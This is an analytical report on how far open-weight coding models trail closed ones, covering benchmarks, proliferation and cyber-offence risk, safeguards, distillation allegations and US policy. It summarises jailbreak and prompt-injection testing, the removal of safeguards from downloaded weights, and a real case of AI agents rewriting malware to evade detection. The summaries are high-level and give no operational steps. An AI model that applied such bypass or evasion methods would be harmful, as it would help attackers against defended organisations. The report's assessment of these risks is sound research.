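Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 65.8% on *SWE-bench Verified*. On a leaderboard of developers' self-reported results for the benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was just below that level on 25 March 2025, at 63.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 passed it on 16 April, with 68.1% and 69.1%. K2 was therefore about three months behind the closed models on this benchmark.

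Other reasonable rules give a shorter lag. Both OpenAI models reason at length before answering, which K2 did not do. Among the models that Moonshot compared without extended reasoning, the first to pass K2's level were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released on 22 May, which makes the lag less than two months. Even if the reasoning models are included, the 3.3-point gap between o3 and K2 is well within the error of two scores on 500 tasks, so one could argue that K2 had caught up with everything released before 22 May.

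CAISI's measurements suggest a longer lag. In November 2025, more than five months after Opus 4's release, K2 Thinking had not reached its level. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it with 74% in April 2026, eleven months after the release. CAISI tested only a few open models in between, so another may have passed Opus 4 earlier.

Published estimates of the lag differ for much the same reasons. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. Its previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

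Epoch AI separately found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This gap differs from the one between open-weight and closed models, because for part of that period the leading open-weight models, notably Meta's Llama, were American.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as the students and assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

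p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and compares the best models from each country over time. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

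CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* matches models by their scores on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. It puts V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind the closed models and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. DeepSeek's own benchmark results also implied a lag of about two months for V4 Pro. The difference between these estimates and CAISI's eight months is most likely due to the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, included two that were not public, and gave equal weight to five fields, only one of which was software engineering. V4 Pro was five points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points behind on a test of abstract reasoning, so the eight-month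 figure is not an estimate of its lag in coding.

Mozilla's estimate is close to Epoch's. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reports that Mozilla arrived at a gap of 4.4 months using data from the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. CAISI isn't disinterested either. The US commerce secretary presented its DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Neither fact shows that the numbers are wrong, but each organization got the result it would have liked.

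All these estimates also leave out unreleased closed models. If a company is holding back a stronger model, the real lag is longer.

### Do public tests flatter open models?

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions come from public GitHub projects, so a model's training data may include them. Developers can also tune a model to a well-known test without copying any answers. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and that its own estimate may therefore be too low.

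CAISI built a private test, PortBench, which gives a model a command-line program in one language and asks it to rewrite the program in another. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. CAISI's results for the two benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 73.6 | 43.8 |
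| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | 73 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 79 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81.0 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public test and by 19 on the private one. On PortBench it was well below the older Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed it was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding.

This is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems. Points are harder to gain near the top of a scale, which is why CAISI's ability estimates use odds. Measured in odds, Opus 4.8's advantage over GLM-5.2 was almost the same on both tests, at about 2.2 to 1. GPT-5.5's advantage over GLM-5.2 did grow, from 1.4 to 1 on SWE-bench Verified, the public test, to about 5 to 1 on PortBench, the private one. But Opus 4.8, a closed model, also beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and trailed it by 17 points on PortBench. GPT-5.4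 mini, also closed, had almost the same pair of scores as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If only open models had inflated public scores, GPT-5.4 mini should have done better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench.

A simpler explanation is that SWE-bench Verified had become too easy to separate strong models, whether open or closed. Results from another new test, DeepSWE, released in May 2026 with 113 tasks from 91 projects, support this. According to VentureBeat, the leading closed models had scored close together on an established public benchmark, but GPT-5.5 led its nearest competitor by 16 points on DeepSWE.

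New tasks are another way to check for contamination, since a model can't have trained on fixes that nobody had written yet. In a SWE-bench Verified ranking reproduced by Willison, the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 scored 75.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6%. On 48 SWE-rebench tasks from the month before January's ranking, M2.5 scored 39.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 51.7%, according to AI-Radar. The wider gap suggests that M2.5 was tuned to the older test, but a month's worth of tasks is a small sample. GLM-5 trailed Opus 4.6 by almost ten points in January but by only 2.5 in the February results listed by AI Productivity.

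Official tests may also underrate open models by failing to draw out everything they can do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The effect could be larger in software engineering. Alibaba's team found that training in one scaffold carried over poorly to others, so a model may do much worse in CAISI's generic agent than in the scaffolds it trained with.

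CAISI used the settings that the developers recommended, and for GLM-5.2 it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test to rule out errors in running the model. But those tests consist of questions and answers, so they show that the model was working properly, not that the scaffold around it was suitable. The closed models had to use the same scaffold, so it put open models at a disadvantage only if they adapt less well to an unfamiliar one. That may be a weakness for a company that wants to put a model into its own software, but it matters much less for one that is free to choose the scaffold.

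### The position in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, open-weight models were doing work that the models of 2025 mostly could not do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

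Open-weight models were still behind the best closed models. Snorkel AI (2026) tested coding agents on its Senior SWE-Bench in July and described Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 as matching the previous generation of models at low cost. The difference between generations was considerable on that test, where Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks on a single try, 40% more than Opus 4.8. On the broader Artificial Analysis index, the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader at the start of September, at 60% of the price.

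In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, which depend heavily on coding and long runs with tools. Epoch's average gap across all subjects was four months. Open coding models therefore probably ended 2026 about half a year behind the best closed models on demanding agent work, and less than that on familiar public tests.

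## What open release meant for arguments about proliferation

A gap of a few months between closed and open-weight models matters for security because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. The worry is proliferation, the spread of a capability to people whom neither its developer nor a government can supervise. The argument is that anyone who runs a model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, and that a model that is good at programming is also good at breaking into computers. If so, when a closed model gains a dangerous ability, anyone can have it once an open-weight model catches up.

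Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, made a version of this argument about Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that models copied from American ones are unlikely to keep their safeguards, and that open release would let their capabilities "spread freely beyond any single government's control".

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration had weighed the argument in July 2024, a month after the release of DeepSeek-Coder-V2. In its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency agreed that release is irreversible and that removing safeguards takes far less money and skill than training a model. It was less sure about cyberattacks. Attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and the agency thought open weights might add most to phishing in the near term.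 It advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them.

NTIA based this advice on marginal risk, the risk that open release adds to what exists anyway. A risk counts only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models that are already out. Another open-weight model that can write phishing emails adds little risk by this standard, because earlier ones can write them too. The first open-weight model that could break into a well-defended company unaided would add a great deal.

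The officials acknowledged that this approach is weak because evidence of danger may appear only after the release. They therefore recommended measuring the lag between closed and open models, so that the abilities of closed models could serve as an early warning.

### Who could run the models

Licence differences between open-weight coding models matter to businesses, but licence terms are unlikely to stop someone who is planning a crime. Mistral barred commercial use of Codestral's weights, then a year later released Devstral under Apache 2.0, which Alibaba also used for Qwen3-Coder. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence, which is almost as permissive but requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Its terms for Kimi K3 in 2026 were stricter. According to TechInformed, some companies that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

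Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The table shows roughly how many gigabytes of memory the weights alone take up when each parameter is stored in 8 bits or in 4, which saves space at some cost in accuracy:

| Model | Parameters | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral | 24 billion | 24 | 12 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 480 | 240 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 1,040 | 520 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 | 1,400 |

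At 4 bits per weight, Devstral fits on one consumer graphics card. K2 at 8 bits needs about a terabyte of memory, nearly all that a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips has. A government or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent such a server, but most people can't run K2 at home. Large models are also more likely to run in commercial data centres, and NTIA pointed out that legal measures such as takedown requests have more effect there. The open models with the most dangerous abilities are therefore somewhat easier to supervise than the small ones, at least when the data centre's owner cooperates.

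Size may also help explain why K2's successor, Kimi K2 Thinking, had relatively few downloads. According to CAISI, in the month after its release it had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Download counts are a poor measure of use because they leave out everyone who reaches a model through a hosted service, and an even poorer measure of danger because a single capable group needs only one copy to cause harm.

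Businesses also had reservations about where the models came from. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in July 2025 that start-ups were building on Qwen while larger companies were more hesitant to adopt Chinese models.

### How well the safeguards worked

In Moonshot's own safety tests, K2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. The company used Promptfoo, a program that generates harmful requests and disguises them. K2 passed every test in which the program asked directly for help with a crime. It passed 58% of the tests when the program kept rewriting its requests to get around refusals, and 56% when the program built up to the request gradually over a conversation. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 passed 21% and 32% of these tests, respectively, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was about level with K2 at 53% and 59%. In the security category, which includes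 requests for malicious code, K2 passed 44% of the tests with rewritten requests and Qwen3-235B passed 78%.

These samples are small. The percentages for disguised criminal requests are consistent with 66 prompts each, so a gap of a few points isn't meaningful. Moonshot included no closed model for comparison, and people had to judge some of the answers. The tests are also weak evidence of what K2 would do as an agent with a command line, which is how an attacker would probably want to use it.

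CAISI sent 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. Security researchers also write exploits, to demonstrate flaws, so a request with no stated motive gives little evidence of whether it is malicious.

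Even perfect refusals would not have prevented misuse, because users who host a model themselves can remove them. CAISI treated its results as a minimum for how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. The developer of a closed model can also add filters that users can't access. Refusal training in an open model still protects against casual misuse and misuse through hosted services, but it does little against a determined attacker. The person running a model has no reason, however, to remove its resistance to hijacking. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried, which hid instructions in emails, documents and calendar entries, took control of GLM-5.2.

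### From coding to cyberattack

If coding skill simply carried over to hacking, models would rank in the same order on both. In CAISI's tests of November 2025, they did not. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and CVE-Bench requires models to exploit known flaws in web applications. The figures are percentages:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
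| GPT-5 (closed) | 63.0 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 56.2 | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | 54.8 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| gpt-oss (open) | 42.6 | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 25.4 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

Opus 4 was the best at repairing software but far behind GPT-5 on Cybench. K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss by almost 14 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost to it by almost ten on Cybench. But the two skills improved together over time. Between R1 in January 2025 and K2 Thinking in November, the scores of the best Chinese open models roughly doubled on all three tests. A developer that trains a better coding agent will probably also make it better at hacking, but a coding score alone is not enough to tell how well a model can hack.

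Kimi K3 was a harder test in July 2026. Moonshot's own benchmarks generally put it ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap between Chinese and American models had closed to "a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

This claim was too strong for hacking. Days before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved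 it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. K3 scored 32% overall, below the 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5 that CAISI had reported earlier that month. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that earlier report and 24% in the K3 assessment, so the comparison isn't exact, but K3 seems to have trailed both models at exploits despite beating them on general benchmarks.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. Four closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial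 access to the network.

A real network would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which nobody was defending. K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route to the end existed. But the comparison with the American models understates how useful K3 was to an attacker, because UK AISI and CAISI tested those models with their outer safeguards switched off, whereas the public gets them with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

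### Misuse in practice

A model from 2024 had already been used in a real attack. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported on LameHug, malicious software sent in emails supposedly from a ministry. The team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. On a victim's computer, the software used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to generate Windows commands for collecting documents and system information. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods.

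This case is limited evidence for the proliferation argument. The attackers reached the model through Hugging Face, which could have cut them off, rather than running it themselves. The commands were also single lines that any competent programmer could have written into the software beforehand. The marginal risk was therefore small by NTIA's standard.

Attackers also use closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation with apparent links to the Russian state that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents modified it until it evaded detection. A group with these skills could presumably have run an open-weight model, but it chose a closed one despite the risk of discovery, perhaps because the closed model was better.

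Anthropic discovered and disrupted the operation, which no developer can do when the weights run on someone else's server. For the same reason, nobody can count how often attackers use open models privately, so comparing known cases makes closed models look worse relative to open ones than they are.

### The copying allegations

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have shortened the lag by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies commonly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and Pan and colleagues openly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on runs by GPT-4o and Claude. The dispute is about distilling covertly, on a large scale and against the provider's terms.

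DeepSeek was the first target of these accusations. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It said Moonshot and MiniMax had targeted Claude's agentic coding and tool use abilities.

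Anthropic reported larger numbers in September. It attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, and 151 million between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to WDEZ. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that, also in September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of having extracted billions of tokens since 2024.

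China has rejected such claims. Its embassy called a White House memo of April 2026 "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, but presented no evidence that its outputs had been used to train K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, the time between the two releases. Other critics, quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Moonshot could still have distilled the model even if doing so was not theft.

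Xian's reply does not rule out that Moonshot used Fable 5 in the last stage of K3's training. Fifteen days is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, so most of K3's ability must have come from elsewhere. But fine-tuning can be quick, and Pan and colleagues needed only a few hundred runs. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

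Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical records, including account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Even if every figure is right, the number of exchanges shows only that a company collected data, not how much its models improved. The evidence on the 2025 models is even weaker, because Anthropic's February statement gives no dates for Moonshot's campaign and the figures for Alibaba start ten months after the release of Qwen3-Coder.

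If distillation explains much of the progress, closed developers can lengthen the lag by guarding their outputs. Kratsios suggested in April that abilities gained by distillation may not hold up as companies get better at detecting and blocking it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the main cause is large-scale training in software environments, which Moonshot and Alibaba described in their own publications, guarding outputs will do little to lengthen the lag.

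### What policymakers concluded

If Chinese laboratories publish their models anyway, an American company that withholds a similar one achieves little. NTIA's test supports this argument, since it counts only risks beyond those from models already available. But the argument holds only for models no more capable than the best open one. In July 2026, publishing the weights of a closed model that could achieve code execution on half of the ExploitBench tasks would have given attackers a capability that K3 did not. NTIA also warned that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another.

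Domestic restrictions in the United States would not bind a laboratory in Beijing, so the US government has relied mainly on export controls on advanced chips, in force since 2022. Whether these controls failed is disputed. Moonshot trained K2 on chips made for the Chinese market and came close to the performance of the closed models, which suggests that the controls did not stop it, though they do seem to have slowed it down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, that Chinese laboratories talk about their lack of computing power "all the time", and Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after K3's launch because demand exceeded its capacity.

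Anthropic argues that Chinese progress is not evidence against export controls, because that progress depends partly on copying, and copying at scale requires advanced chips. The White House accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips abroad. If that is true, K3 shows that enforcement was poor and is weaker evidence of what well-enforced controls could do.

Chan pointed out that a company without enough chips to serve its customers has more reason to publish its weights, because other companies can then run the model on their own hardware. The controls may therefore have delayed Chinese models while making their developers more willing to release them openly, which makes it harder to judge how well the controls prevent proliferation.

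The Trump administration wanted open models to come from the United States too. It released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, the day after Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), describes open models as having "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan leaves the decision to release a model to its developer, but promises researchers and start-ups better access to computing power and directs NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. Some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

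OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks later, and its large lead in downloads over K2 Thinking suggests that an American open model can compete for users. Releasing such models is a policy for influence because it gives people an alternative to Chinese models. It does nothing to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and could speed their spread if American open models became the strongest. Dean Ball of OpenAI, also quoted by Krywko, warned in July 2026 that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Chan thought giving up on open weights would be a mistake.

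The remaining option is to assume that an ability will probably spread and use the lag to prepare. When a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw, defenders have some months to use the same model to find and fix such flaws. NTIA expected models with offensive skills to help defenders in this way, and CAISI's regular tests of Chinese models provide much of the monitoring NTIA recommended. But the lag helps only organisations that act during it. K3's one complete attack was on a small, weakly defended network, and the owners of such networks are often the slowest to install patches.
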